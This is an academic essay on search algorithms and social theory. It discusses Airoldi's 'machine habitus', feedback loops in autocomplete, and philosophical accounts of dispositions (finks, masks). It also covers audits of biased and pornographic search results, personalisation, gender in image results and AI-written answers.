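| Aligned | Reinforcement | Co-production |
| Not aligned | Transformation | Disillusionment |

Someone who always clicks on the same newspaper and keeps finding it near the top is in the first situation. Transformation occurs if the engine keeps showing her unfamiliar sources and she gradually comes to like them. A librarian who knows how the engine handles quotation marks and words her query accordingly co-produces her results with it. The woman looking for the Norton pub might be disillusioned if she searched on a desktop computer and got the publishing company.

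Airoldi's scheme would put the librarian and a first-time user on a borrowed phone in the same low-asymmetry column, although only the librarian is in a position to resist a nudge. The librarian understands the system, whereas the first-time user may understand nothing about it and be in the column only because the system has no data on them.

Over time, these interactions affect boundaries. A symbolic boundary is a distinction people draw between kinds of people or things, such as serious and popular music. It becomes a social boundary when it affects who gets money, education or prestige. Airoldi distinguishes four effects by whether the system works on individual users or across a whole platform, and by whether it reinforces existing distinctions or changes them. From the least to the most consequential for who holds power, they are:

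- **Boundary differentiation** reinforces an individual user's preferences, as in a filter bubble.
- **Boundary fragmentation** nudges individual users towards things they don't know.
- **Boundary normalisation** reinforces what is already common across the platform. Cavalcante Silva gives Google's autocomplete as the example.
- **Boundary reconfiguration** changes the distinctions for everyone from above. Google's Panda update of 2011 would be a case if it changed which sites people regard as good.

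Rödl calls the third effect "normalisation" and Cavalcante Silva calls the same effect "mobilization". Rödl's word suits it better, because suggesting the most common searches makes them look normal. Airoldi himself calls the four scenarios "static approximations", since users and systems both keep changing.

### Autocomplete, from past searches to new ones

Autocomplete makes the loop easy to follow, because its suggestions come mainly from a log of other people's searches. When someone accepts a suggestion, her search goes into the log that produces the next person's suggestions.

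An invented example shows what this can do. Suppose everyone who types "science kits for" is shopping for either boys or girls, and 60 per cent have boys in mind. Before there were suggestions, the log matched these intentions. Autocomplete now puts the commoner ending first. If 30 per cent of searchers accept whatever comes first and the others type what they intended, the share of searches ending in "boys" becomes

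0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72

No one has changed their mind at this point. The log stays at 72 per cent for "boys", while 60 per cent of shoppers still have boys in mind. A small difference in that starting share can greatly change the result. If 51 per cent had boys in mind, the log would settle at 65.7 per cent for "boys", but if 49 per cent did, "girls" would come first and the log would settle at 34.3 per cent for "boys".

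For this to be reproduction in Bourdieu's sense, the suggestions must also affect what people think of. Suppose that each month the share of shoppers with boys in mind moves a tenth of the way towards the share in the log. It rises from 60 to 61.2 per cent in the first month and reaches about 72 per cent after a year, when the share in the log is about 81 per cent.

A figure of 72 per cent in the log is therefore poor evidence about the culture it came from. It could come from a public in which 72 per cent have boys in mind and ignore the suggestions, or equally from one in which 60 per cent have boys in mind and 30 per cent of all searchers accept whatever comes first. Google could distinguish the two cases by withholding suggestions from a random group of searchers and comparing what they type with what other searchers type. An outside researcher who sees only the suggestions can't do this,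 and so can't tell whether autocomplete is changing people or only distorting the logs.

The loop also includes people who publish web pages. A toy shop that notices the popular phrase may write a page for it, which gives the ranking system something new to rank and shoppers something new to click on.

*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* considers who can interrupt such loops. It draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that people who know how an institution classifies them may change their behaviour in response, or dispute the category. People who never see the category can't knowingly do either. The paper's example is American lending. Anyone could see on a map which neighbourhoods lenders had marked as bad risks, but individual credit scores made it harder for people to act together against the practice. Autocomplete lies somewhere in between, since users can see the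 suggestion but not the searches behind it.

Language models add another step to the loop. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes users' choices as data that train a model, which then affects what those users prefer. It also cites research on "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models represent the original data less and less well. If shops use language models to write their pages about science kits, and later models train on those pages, some of what they learn about shoppers will come from earlier models.

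### Asking how a system was socialised

Studies of bias usually look for departures from a standard. If the standard is search frequency, the obvious choice, autocomplete makes no error when it puts "boys" first, because that search is more common. Airoldi wants sociologists to go further and ask about culture, socialisation and practice. For science kits, this means asking whose searches the system learned from, how those people came to make them, and how the suggestion affects a parent who had no preference before seeing it.

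Rödl lists four lines of research that Airoldi proposes: following the creators, the users, the medium and the algorithm. A researcher could interview the engineers who chose to rank endings by popularity, watch parents as they shop, study how the search box limits what people do, or send the system many half-finished queries to see what it returns. Each of these might reveal something that counting wrong suggestions would not. Cavalcante Silva stresses that Airoldi looks beyond the designers to the "trainers", the people who knowingly or unknowingly prepare the data, who here include everyone who has searched for a science kit.

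The drawback is that a finding that a system reproduces a pattern doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. A system that learned to put emergency numbers above adverts for clinics would be reproducing a pattern too. A researcher who wants to criticise the suggestion about boys needs an argument about equality, and the concept of habitus doesn't supply one. Airoldi does have an ideal of his own, which is that machines should be "ignorant". He means that they should exchange information with people on more equal terms, instead of having all the information about people who know nothing about them.

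### Whether "agent" does any work

Airoldi denies that machines are conscious or understand anything, but says that they "contribute practically to the reproduction of society". Near the end of the book, in a passage that Rödl quotes, he says that power ultimately lies in the "hierarchical culture sedimented within" the algorithmic code, not in the code itself. By this culture he means the aims of platform owners and designers, together with the habits and prejudices of the people whose behaviour trains the machine.

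Airoldi's defenders can argue that the algorithm is more than a channel for other people's agency because it generalises. A ranking system that has learned from shoppers will also rank pages for products released that morning, and it may combine old patterns in ways that none of its trainers did. It also changes as people use it, and a change in its training can alter what millions of people see. These are good reasons to study it separately from its makers.

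There are reasons to say that a search algorithm has learned dispositions, but it is less clear that these make it an agent. Bourdieu's usage supports Airoldi here, because he counts people as agents even when they act from trained habit without deliberating. A lack of deliberation therefore can't disqualify a machine. A ranking system would be an agent in Bourdieu's sense if acting from acquired dispositions were all that his agents did.

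But Bourdieu's agents also compete for money, education and recognition, and their habitus shapes what they want from the competition. The woman from the poor street avoids galleries partly because she expects to feel humiliated there. A ranking system neither gains nor loses prestige with the quality of its results, although its owner may. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes how, once people recognise certain phrases as typical of machine-written text, avoiding them can become a sign of competence. Writers avoid these phrases to look competent, and Airoldi's account gives a language model no comparable motive.

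Calling an algorithm a "social agent" is therefore mostly a way of advising sociologists to include trained systems among the things that shape social life. The advice is useful, but a researcher could follow it and call them "trained systems" throughout without changing the model's stages, interactions or boundary effects.

### The missing body, and the problem of change

Bourdieu thought that habitus was partly physical. He quoted an old villager who said that peasants used to walk with bowed legs and bent arms, like a man wielding a scythe. Townspeople could recognize them by their gait. A ranking system has no body, so one may doubt that it has a habitus in anything like Bourdieu's sense.

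The history of the word offers a partial answer. Panofsky's habitus was mainly mental, and Thomas Aquinas denied that the body could acquire a habitus. Romele and Rodighiero also take Bourdieu's interest in bodies to mean that habitus shows itself mainly or only in what people do, so they argue that studying a machine from its outputs is faithful to his method.

These replies don't address how the body makes habitus so hard to lose. Someone who moves to the capital at forty may keep her accent for life, even if she wants to lose it. Google can restore last month's version of a ranker or retrain it on different data, and Navboost drops clicks after 13 months. If habitus has to be durable, a machine has it only as long as its operators keep its dispositions stable.

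This bears on an older complaint that Bourdieu leaves people little room to change. Cavalcante Silva notes that Airoldi recognises limitations in the original concept but spends little time on the criticism that habitus works like a "print". Machines partly have the opposite problem, because retraining may change them quickly. Between retrainings, though, they can show what Bourdieu called hysteresis in people, when habits formed in one set of conditions persist into another where they no longer work. If the pub in Rochester closed tomorrow, the search algorithm could keep favouring its page for months because of old clicks.

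The sociologist Margaret Archer thinks that rapid social change has made this condition general. Carrigan (2015), in *Reframing Margaret Archer's critique of habitus*, puts her view in Bourdieu's terms: past experience no longer gives people workable guidance, so they have to reflect on their situation to decide what to do. She accepts that routine once guided most action but thinks the conditions that made this possible no longer exist. In a search engine, engineers do the reflecting when they notice that results are out of date and build systems to favour fresh pages. If Archer is right that agents increasingly need to reflect, a description of the ranking system alone omits the reflection that engineers provide.

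### Actor-network theory and the trouble with entanglement

Sociologists of technology had long included machines in their accounts of social life. Actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon, John Law and others developed, counts both humans and non-humans as actors and explains events by following the connections between them. It treats agency as distributed over the whole network. When the woman searches for the pub, the actors include her phone, the pub's website, the index, the engineers and earlier searchers, because each affects what she sees.

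Airoldi expects his propositions to be unsurprising to readers who know this literature, and says that his purpose is "to restate the obvious in a sociologically less obvious fashion". But machine habitus may add more than he suggests. It applies only to things that have learned from data, whereas actor-network theory counts a phone as an actor as readily as a ranking system. Habitus is also meant to explain why people who have never met make similar choices, which is hard to do by following connections between them.

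Airoldi applies Bourdieu's account of learned dispositions to machines, which Bourdieu himself would probably have refused to do. Romele and Rodighiero report that Bourdieu dismissed Latour's equal treatment of humans and non-humans as a "mere literary game". He thought that people's actions and desires have a symbolic dimension that things lack.

Romele and Rodighiero still think that Bourdieu describes digital technology better than Latour does. They argue that Latour's picture suited the web of the 2000s, when users moved from page to page and from person to person, but is less suited to companies that sort users into clusters. As "visual proof" they compare three kinds of diagram. Bourdieu plotted tastes as unconnected points, with similar tastes closer together. Researchers at Latour's laboratory drew networks with lines between the points. Current machine learning methods produce plots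 that look more like Bourdieu's.

A resemblance between diagrams is weak evidence about how companies treat people. Google's search engine also doesn't clearly support either side, because RankEmbed finds near neighbours in a space, much as Bourdieu's diagrams would suggest, but PageRank follows links through a network.

Cavalcante Silva raises a different difficulty. Airoldi calls humans and machines "entangled" but never explains how this fits with the rest of his vocabulary. Some scholars use the term for things that have no separate existence, but cultural alignment is a match between a user's dispositions and a machine's, which requires two sets of dispositions to compare.

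The conflict disappears if entanglement only means that each side has helped to form the other. English and French have borrowed thousands of words from each other, but a linguist can still tell them apart. In the science kit example, what shoppers have in mind and what the log records affect each other every month, but they are different quantities and an experiment could measure both. Airoldi might not welcome this defence. Cavalcante Silva reads him as holding that tracing causal relations between algorithms and social change yields only technocratic and fatalist accounts. But it is hard to see why an experiment that withholds suggestions would be fatalist, and without some such test, "reproduction" would do little more than redescribe the loop.

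### Habitus machines and the making of ignorance

Alberto Romele applies Bourdieu's concept of habitus to algorithms in a way that does not require the machine to be an agent. In their article, he and Rodighiero call algorithms "habitus machines" because these produce and reproduce habitus in people by treating users as members of clusters. In Airoldi's account, by contrast, the machine itself has acquired a habitus.

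Romele and Rodighiero give the example of the dating app Tinder, which used to score users' desirability and show them people with similar scores. Users mostly saw the partners available to someone of their standing, much as Bourdieu thought people come to want what they can have. Tinder says it has dropped the score. Romele and Rodighiero call the general pattern "personalization without personality", because a service can closely fit a person's behaviour while ignoring what distinguishes her from others who behave the same way.

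They also accept that this makes people sound like puppets of their group, as critics said of Bourdieu's own theory. They answer that Bourdieu wanted people to understand what had shaped them so that they could resist it together, through politics. They use "Dark Bourdieu" for algorithmic practices that classify people as he did but without that aim. In his later book, *Digital habitus*, Romele adds that the power of these machines depends partly on people's hopes and fears about them. A searcher who believes that Google knows what she wants may accept a suggestion she would otherwise have ignored.

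Malte Rödl, who reviewed Airoldi's book, has since attributed the effects of search to a wider set of causes. In *Google Search and the creation of ignorance*, Haider and Rödl (2023) describe four ways people come not to know things about the climate crisis. People avoid information because of climate anxiety, search terms get gamed, the design of the service keeps emissions out of view, and query suggestions lead people into "data voids", searches for which there is little reliable material. Google's software and business model provide the conditions in each case, but users and the producers of web pages help create and maintain the ignorance.

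In a data void, autocomplete suggests a phrase because people have searched for it, and the user clicks. Campaigners may have published pages that use the phrase, but few scientists have. Describing the ranking system's dispositions covers only part of this, since the same system would have given the user good information if scientists had written about the phrase. Haider and Rödl show how such things happen through four short case studies, which can't establish how often they happen or which participant matters most. The last question is important to anyone who wants to fix the problem, because the people who can rewrite the suggestions are not the ones who can publish better pages.

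### Language models and the habitus of a persona

Sociologists have recently applied these ideas to language models, which some search engines now use to write answers. Echániz Jiménez (2025), in *Artificial Linguistic Habitus*, calls such models "active agents" that internalise and reproduce social structures. Rama and Airoldi (2025) tested a more specific version of this idea in *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika to play people such as humanities professors, construction workers and hairdressers, then held 39 interviews with them. They found class-based regularities in how the chatbots described people's tastes and ways of life.

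A chatbot that portrays a professor and a construction worker with different tastes has learned to associate taste with class. This doesn't show that the chatbot itself has the taste of any class, just as playing a duke doesn't show that an actor had an aristocratic upbringing. Rama and Airoldi also found that design features accounted for part of the pattern, so training data can't explain all of it.

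A larger study lets us check such associations against real people. For *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used data on 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey about the arts. The researchers gave three models from the first half of 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) each respondent's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and place of residence, and asked which of 17 kinds of music such a person would like. Repeating this produced 554,940 artificial respondents.

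The artificial respondents liked far too many genres. Real people liked 24 per cent of the genres on average, while GPT-4.1's versions of them liked 46 per cent. For example, 19 per cent of real respondents liked folk music, compared with 82 per cent of GPT-4.1's. The models also failed to reproduce which tastes go together. Across all 136 pairs of genres, the strength of the association in the artificial data barely correlated with its strength in the survey (0.06). Liking hip-hop and liking bluegrass were almost unrelated among real people but strongly linked in the artificial data.

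The results on class are the most relevant to Bourdieu. Income had little to do with musical taste in the survey, but in the models' artificial data, richer people were clearly more likely to enjoy classical music and jazz. Ma and colleagues compare this pattern to the mid-twentieth-century hierarchies of class and taste, which Americans had largely given up.

This counts against the simplest form of machine habitus, in which a system absorbs the culture of the people around it and passes it on. A defender could reply that the models learned from writing about taste, including novels, old criticism and perhaps sociology textbooks, and reproduce that culture faithfully. This may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If defenders treat accurate copies as successful socialisation and distorted ones as socialisation by some other culture, no result could count against the theory.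 To test it, researchers would have to say beforehand which texts a model learned from and what pattern those texts should produce.

Stability is a further problem. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) uses "machine culture" to mean regularities in what language models produce. It describes this behaviour as culturally recognisable but internally unstable, and explicitly says the regularities are not stable mental schemas. If this is right, Bourdieu's word "durable" fits these systems badly, and a change of persona or wording may be enough to remove the supposed habitus.

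Language models also don't follow the order of Airoldi's stages. After the main training, companies fine-tune their models, using people's judgements to change how the models respond. *Autocompleting inequality* argues that this reshapes the inequality the models would otherwise reproduce, and that commercial aims have the most influence on how it is reshaped. Airoldi compared the designers' contribution to genes, which are present before upbringing begins. In a fine-tuned model, much of that contribution comes after the main training, when the company has seen what the model learned and decided which parts to keep.

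## Whether software can have dispositions, and how they are measured

Airoldi assumes in his account of machine habitus that a ranking system can have dispositions. It plainly can on the simple analysis, by which a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C came about. But philosophers have found cases where a thing has the disposition and wouldn't do M, or would do M without having the disposition. Search engines produce similar cases, because the company that runs one can change its results once people complain about them.

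### Finks and masks

In 1994 C. B. Martin described an "electro-fink", a device connected to a dead electrical wire that makes the wire live when a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, even though it is now dead. In reverse, the device cuts off a live wire on contact, so a wire that is disposed to conduct never does. David Lewis noted in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a fast circuit-breaker comes close to this second case. He also imagined a sorcerer who leaves a glass alone but will make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. Lewis thought the glass must be fragile because it is exactly like other fragile glasses from the same production line.

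Software can contain a fink, a mechanism that changes a thing's disposition when the conditions for testing it arise. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. An inspector who concluded from these tests that a car was disposed to run cleanly on the road would have been wrong, however often she repeated them.

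A mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its expression. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird, someone packs a fragile glass so well that it would survive a blow, though the glass itself is unchanged. A mimic produces the expected effect without the disposition. Lewis imagined a man who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish breaks when struck, but nobody would call it fragile. Similarly, if pranksters agree to link to an insulting page so that it tops the results for a politician's name, the search engine's ranking system may seem to favour insults, even though it favours only links.

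Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis against these examples. They say the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but only to break when struck without the packing. Lewis instead changed the analysis. In his version, a fragile glass must have some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would join with the blow to cause the breaking if the glass kept that property for long enough. This handles finks, which take the property away, but it less easily handles the packed glass, which keeps its structure and still doesn't break.

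David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. A fragile glass would break in most situations where something strikes it, even if its present box would protect it. Unlike the simple analysis, their account also allows one thing to be more disposed than another to do something. Critics object that no one knows how to count or weigh infinitely many possible cases. This problem is less severe for a search engine, because an investigator can list queries, places and dates and sample from the list.

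### Noble's searches, and the same searches in 2022

Safiya Noble, who teaches information studies and gender studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, recorded the best-known case of an objectionable tendency in search results. She combined the US census's racial and ethnic categories with the gender categories and searched Google for the combinations. She recalls in Social Science Space's *Safiya Noble on Search Engines* (2024) that in a trial run in 2010, the first result for "Black girls" was a pornographic site. In 2011 and 2012 the query returned a series of such sites and adverts, as did "Asian girls" and "Latina girls". She looked at the first page of results because most people never go beyond it.

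In July and August 2022, the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote repeated several of the searches in Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* and tried some in other languages.

| Search | What Noble recorded | Google in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| "Black girls", web results | Pornographic sites and adverts (2011 and 2012) | Mostly information relevant to Black teenagers |
| "Asian girls", web results | Pornographic sites | Some pornographic links on the first page, and adverts for dating sites |
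| "filles noires" (French for "Black girls"), web results | Not recorded | About half of the links on the first page were pornographic |
| "unprofessional hair", images | Black women (2016) | Black women with natural hair, and pictures from articles about bias in Google's results |
| "why are black women so", autocomplete | "angry", "loud", "mean", "attractive" (2013) | No suggestions |
| "why are black people so", autocomplete | "loud", "athletic", "lazy", "fast" (2013) | "so good at running", "tall" |

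Neither Noble nor Habgood-Coote measured how often other people saw these results. Noble read a small number of pages closely, and Habgood-Coote reported what he saw on particular days. The French searches have no earlier record for comparison, so they show that French results in 2022 resembled English results from ten years earlier, but not that the French results had stayed the same over that time.

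### Removed, masked, or never one disposition

Google's engineers may have removed the tendency behind the English results for "Black girls" by changing the ranking function so that pornography no longer scored well for the names of groups of people. Or they may have masked the tendency with a filter that removes pornography after ranking. It is also possible that the web changed instead, because people published and clicked on different pages. Any of these would have produced much the same results page in 2022.

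Results for similar searches help distinguish a patch from a fix. If engineers had removed a general tendency to sexualise women of colour, the results for "Asian girls" and "filles noires" should have improved too, but they had improved much less than those for "Black girls". Habgood-Coote concluded that Google had probably patched the problem without fixing it. In 2020, journalists had also found that Google's keyword tool for advertisers, which shows which searches go together, still offered overwhelmingly pornographic suggestions for "Black girls". The tool is a separate product, so this isn't direct evidence about ranking, but it suggests that Google's data still contained the association.

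Autocomplete gives better evidence of a mask, which stops a disposition from showing without removing it. When a common half-finished question brings up no suggestions, something seems to be blocking them. When Habgood-Coote shortened his query to "why are Black people", Google offered "why are Black people attacking Asians", so the block seems to have missed the shorter query. The results for "unprofessional hair", by contrast, reflect a change in the web, where articles about the bias had become some of the most relevant pages for the query.

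Whether the filter masks a disposition or removes it also depends on what counts as part of the search engine. Choi argues that a glass with a built-in mechanism that would destroy its weak structure on impact isn't fragile, although several philosophers disagree. If he is right and Google's filter is part of the search engine, then the search engine no longer has the disposition, though the ranking system without the filter still does. Someone who says "the algorithm" is still racist and someone who says Google has fixed it could both be right, if the first means the ranking system and the second means the whole search engine.

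Google Search's pattern of sexualising women of colour may also have been a collection of narrow tendencies, with a common source in what people publish and click on, rather than a single disposition. A single disposition of this kind would be what philosophers call multi-track, meaning that it has several triggers or several expressions, as fragility might cover both shattering when struck and cracking when twisted. It would show up in links and pictures, for several groups and in many languages. But Google releases some features one language at a time, and web ranking, image search and autocomplete are partly separate systems.

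Manley and Wasserman's account makes this more a matter of degree. Suppose an auditor draws up twelve queries, for three groups of women in four languages. In 2012 all twelve return pornography on the first page, and in 2022 seven do. The broad disposition has weakened from 100 per cent to 58 per cent. But if the five repaired queries make up 80 per cent of all the searches people make, only 20 per cent of searches now return pornography. The 58 per cent figure is more useful for judging whether engineers dealt with the cause, and the 20 per cent figure for judging how many people still see the results.

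### Four objections

A search engine can have dispositions even though its code and data fix what it does, just as a glass is fragile even though its molecular structure fixes whether it breaks. Most philosophers accept that at least some dispositions have a causal basis, a property that produces the behaviour when the trigger occurs. For a ranking system's dispositions, the obvious causal basis is its code and learned parameters.

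The objection is stronger against explanations. Molière made fun of a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it puts people to sleep. "Google returned pornography because it was disposed to" is no better. But although an outsider usually can't inspect the causal basis, she can test the disposition. She can also compare two search engines that have quite different code. In August 2022 Bing completed "why are Black women so" with "masculine", "sassy" and "obese", which showed a tendency to offer demeaning stereotypes that Google also had in 2013.

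Another objection is that the tendency belongs to the users. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) discusses racist search results and states that algorithms "learn and reflect the values of their users", and that Google's developers hardly engage in deliberate racism. Google gave a similar explanation in 2004, when an antisemitic site was its top result for "Jew". It said that people looking for information were more likely to type "Judaism" or "Jewish people", while "Jew" on its own often appeared in antisemitic contexts.

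The same code would return different pages on a different web with different users. This is a serious problem if dispositions must be intrinsic, meaning that they depend only on what the thing itself is like. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, and her examples include weight, visibility and vulnerability. An astronaut weighs less on the moon even though she herself hasn't changed. Sydney Shoemaker had earlier given the example of a key that loses its disposition to open his front door when someone changes the lock. On this view, a ranking system can be disposed to return pornography for the query "Black girls" partly because of what is on the web.

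Lewis, Johnston and George Molnar all held that dispositions are intrinsic, and Seungbae Park disputes both McKitrick's definition and her examples. Defenders of the intrinsic view can redescribe the key as disposed to open locks of a certain shape, which remains true whatever happens to the door. The equivalent for a ranking system would be a disposition to promote whatever searchers click on and site owners optimise for. This description helps predict what the system would do on a different web. It also undermines the objection about users, because the disposition to follow clicks belongs to the system even if the clicks come from outside it. Many of the clicks are now inside the system anyway, because the search engine stores them.

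A ranking system can have a disposition of its own even if its designers put it there. Glass-blowers can make a joint less fragile by heating it and letting it cool slowly, but the fragility that remains is in the glass. A ranking system can also have tendencies that its designers never noticed. When an interviewer for Social Science Space asked whether Google had acted intentionally, Noble said she was more interested in outcomes. She thought, though, that the small number of Black and Latino employees made it less likely that anyone at the company would test for such results.

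The comparison with glass fails over longer periods because Google's engineers can change their system every day, whereas a glass-blower cannot alter a vase after selling it. The engineers are more like Lewis's sorcerer, ready to step in if something embarrassing happens. Knowing the ranking system may be enough to predict next week's results for "Black girls", but predicting the results two years after a scandal also requires knowing how the company responds to scandals, which is a disposition of the company.

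Dispositions don't have to last, so a tendency can be one even if any update could end it, though a sceptic might disagree. Lewis mentions that annoyances can make a man irascible and that peace and quiet can soothe him again, and the man really was irascible in between.

An update can replace a disposition's causal basis without changing the results. Suppose engineers replace a hand-written rule with a learned model, and both rank health agencies above blogs. D. M. Armstrong identified a disposition with its causal basis, so on his view the update replaces the old disposition with a new one. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson held that a disposition is the property of having some causal basis or other that produces the relevant behavior, so on their view the disposition is the same. Most auditors need only the second view, but they should still repeat their tests after the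 update, because the rule and the model may give the same results on the queries people have tried but different results on others.

### Bias without a character

Any artefact has dispositions, but a character trait such as honesty or cruelty requires much more. An honest woman tells the truth both to her friends and on her tax return, at least partly because honesty matters to her. If she told the truth only because she was bad at lying, people would not call her honest, even if she never said anything false.

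Calling a ranking system biased can simply mean that its outputs favour or demean one group across a range of cases. Bias in this sense is a disposition that requires no attitude. Calling the system racist in the way a person is racist would also attribute to it contempt or indifference towards the people concerned, and a list of links is not evidence of either. The weaker charge may still be serious. If an interviewer rejects a job applicant because of a stereotype picked up from image results, the software's lack of feelings about her does not reduce the harm.

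The same contempt seems to run through the links, pictures and suggestions in Noble's examples. These came from partly separate Google systems that drew on the same web and the same public. Their consistency is therefore better evidence about the web and the public than about a personality in the software, although one set of attitudes would explain it in a person.

### Separating a tendency from noise

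Two people who type the same query may get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. The company may have updated its index between their searches, or included one of them in an experiment. An auditor testing whether a search engine's results depend on who is searching therefore has to measure how much the results vary for other reasons.

Anikó Hannák and colleagues devised a way to separate personalisation from noise, first published in 2013 and described at greater length in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017). They compared real users' results with those of identical control accounts that had no history, and compared the control accounts with one another to measure noise. *Evaluating Web Search Engines Results for Personalization and User Tracking* (2022) summarises the finding that users' results differed from a control's more than the controls' results differed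 among themselves. In the 2013 paper, which covered 200 recruited users, an average of 11.7 per cent of Google's results differed because of personalisation.

The same method could test whether Noble's results reflected the searcher's browsing history. Suppose an auditor opens three accounts in one city and visits pornographic sites for a month from account A, but not from B or C. Every day the auditor searches for "Black girls" from all three at the same moment. On an average day B and C share nine of their ten links, so noise accounts for one link. If A and B also share nine, A's history makes no visible difference, but if they share only six, history seems to account for three of the four links that differ.

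The auditor can also calculate how likely her result would be by chance. If history made no difference, the three accounts would be interchangeable, so each pair would be equally likely to be the most alike on a given day. B and C would then have a 1/3 chance of being the closest pair on one day, and a (1/3)⁵ chance, or 1 in 243, of being the closest five days running. This assumes the days are independent, which they may not be. If Google put account A into a month-long experiment, A would differ from the others every day for a reason unrelated to its history. Such an accident would matter much less with twenty accounts of each kind.

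Searches can also affect one another. In the autumn of 2012, Hannák and colleagues found that searching Google for "hawaii" could change the results if the same person searched for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, soon afterwards. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they left at least eleven minutes between searches. Otherwise, their results would have partly reflected their own earlier queries. They found no such effect on Bing or DuckDuckGo.

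Noble doubts that personalisation explains much. She cites a study of thousands of searches in which people overwhelmingly got the same results, sometimes in a different order. *Evaluating Web Search Engines Results for Personalization and User Tracking* also describes experiments by Fernando, Du and Ashman, who found little variation whether or not they were signed in or had personalisation turned on. This makes it more likely that others saw what Noble saw. But if everyone gets the same objectionable page, comparing accounts will show no difference. To detect a tendency that affects everyone, an auditor has to compare queries, for example "Black girls" with "white girls", on many days and in many places. She should also treat each page as one observation. Five pornographic links out of ten on one French page came from a single ranking on a single day, so they are much weaker evidence than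 pornographic links on five pages from ten separate searches.

Publicizing test queries can also distort the measurement. Noble hesitated when asked what a search for Black women athletes would return, because people at Google know about her work and may have changed the results she talks about. A query that has appeared in a famous book is no longer representative of other queries. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some of their queries unpublished.

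### Gender in image results

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), the psychologists Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio tested whether image search results reflect a society's gender inequality. They searched Google Images for "person" in each country's main language and recorded the share of men among the first 100 pictures. In samples of 37 and 52 countries, that share was higher in countries with greater gender inequality, as measured by a national index.

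They then ran experiments with 395 people in the United States. Participants saw sets of pictures for occupations they were unlikely to know, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). Some saw about nine men for every woman, as in the results from the more unequal countries, and others saw roughly equal numbers. Those who saw equal numbers gave less male-biased judgements about who worked in the occupation and were more likely to choose a woman as a job candidate.

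Vlasceanu and Amodio combine the two parts to suggest a cycle, in which an unequal society produces unequal results, which lead people to make unequal decisions. They tested each half separately, and nobody has yet followed the whole cycle from hiring decisions back to image results. The comparison between countries is a correlation, and because it used a different word for "person" in each language, some of the difference could come from how people use the word. The experiments support a causal claim because participants were randomly assigned the pictures they saw. However, the experiments measured judgements made straight after looking at pictures of unfamiliar jobs, whereas someone choosing a nurse or a plumber already has an idea of what one looks like.

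The choice of benchmark can decide whether an audit finds bias. Rohrbach and colleagues (2026) ran two audits of Google image search in several countries, using political queries, and describe the evidence that women are under-represented as mixed. Women consistently appeared less often than men and made up well under half of the people shown. But if a parliament is 30 per cent women and the images are 35 per cent women, then women are under-represented compared with an equal split and over-represented compared with the parliament. A critic who thinks search results should describe the world as it is would be satisfied, but one who fears that such pictures discourage women from standing for office would not, and a larger sample can't settle their disagreement.

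### Audits of AI-written answers

A list of links for one query usually changes little from minute to minute, apart from the kinds of noise described above. A language model often chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently every time, and its dispositions are probabilities. If an answer about a medicine leaves out a warning, the auditor has to send the question repeatedly to find out whether that happens in one answer out of a hundred or in ninety.

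Most audits instead send many different questions to measure a tendency across a subject. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. They compared Google's AI-written answers with its featured snippets, passages that Google copies from a web page and displays prominently. The two were inconsistent with each other on 33 per cent of the results pages where both appeared. Medical safeguards, such as advice to see a doctor, appeared in only 11 per cent of the AI-written answers and 7 per cent of the snippets.

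Low rates of medical safeguards across so many queries are good evidence of a tendency to leave them out. But a parent who asks how a baby should sleep may see an AI-written answer and a snippet that give conflicting advice on the same page, and an audit that scored the whole page would not describe either system.

### What stays hidden from an auditor

Controlled queries can establish what a search engine returned to the accounts that sent them. Bodo and colleagues point out that what other people see is normally private, so society has no overall view of it. They built Robin, a browser plug-in that records what consenting volunteers see on certain websites. This method captures real use, including habits researchers would not think to simulate. However, it lacks the control that made the paired accounts informative, because two volunteers who see different results may also differ in age,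 home town and search history.

Neither method reveals the causal basis. For example, an outsider can only infer from nearby queries whether the results for "Black girls" changed because engineers retrained a ranker or because they added a filter. With access to the code and data, she could test this by switching off any filter and sending the query again. To learn why Google had added the filter, she would still need the company's emails or its engineers' testimony.

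## When describing software by its goals is justified

Describing a search engine by a goal ought to change what someone expects it to do. Someone who knows that the engine tends to rank health agencies above blogs can predict its results for "flu symptoms" without supposing that it is trying to do anything. But suppose an agency publishes a page full of errors. If she knows only the tendency, she would expect the page to rank well anyway. If she thinks the engine is trying to put reliable pages first, she should expect the page to drop once there is some sign of the errors.

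### Three stances and a thermostat

Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics and what she knows about the thing's material. From the design stance, she relies on how it works and what it is for, as when she expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour she set, assuming it isn't broken. From the intentional stance, she treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it would believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. People play chess against computers this way. They look for the computer's best move and expect it to play that move, because they couldn't trace its calculations.

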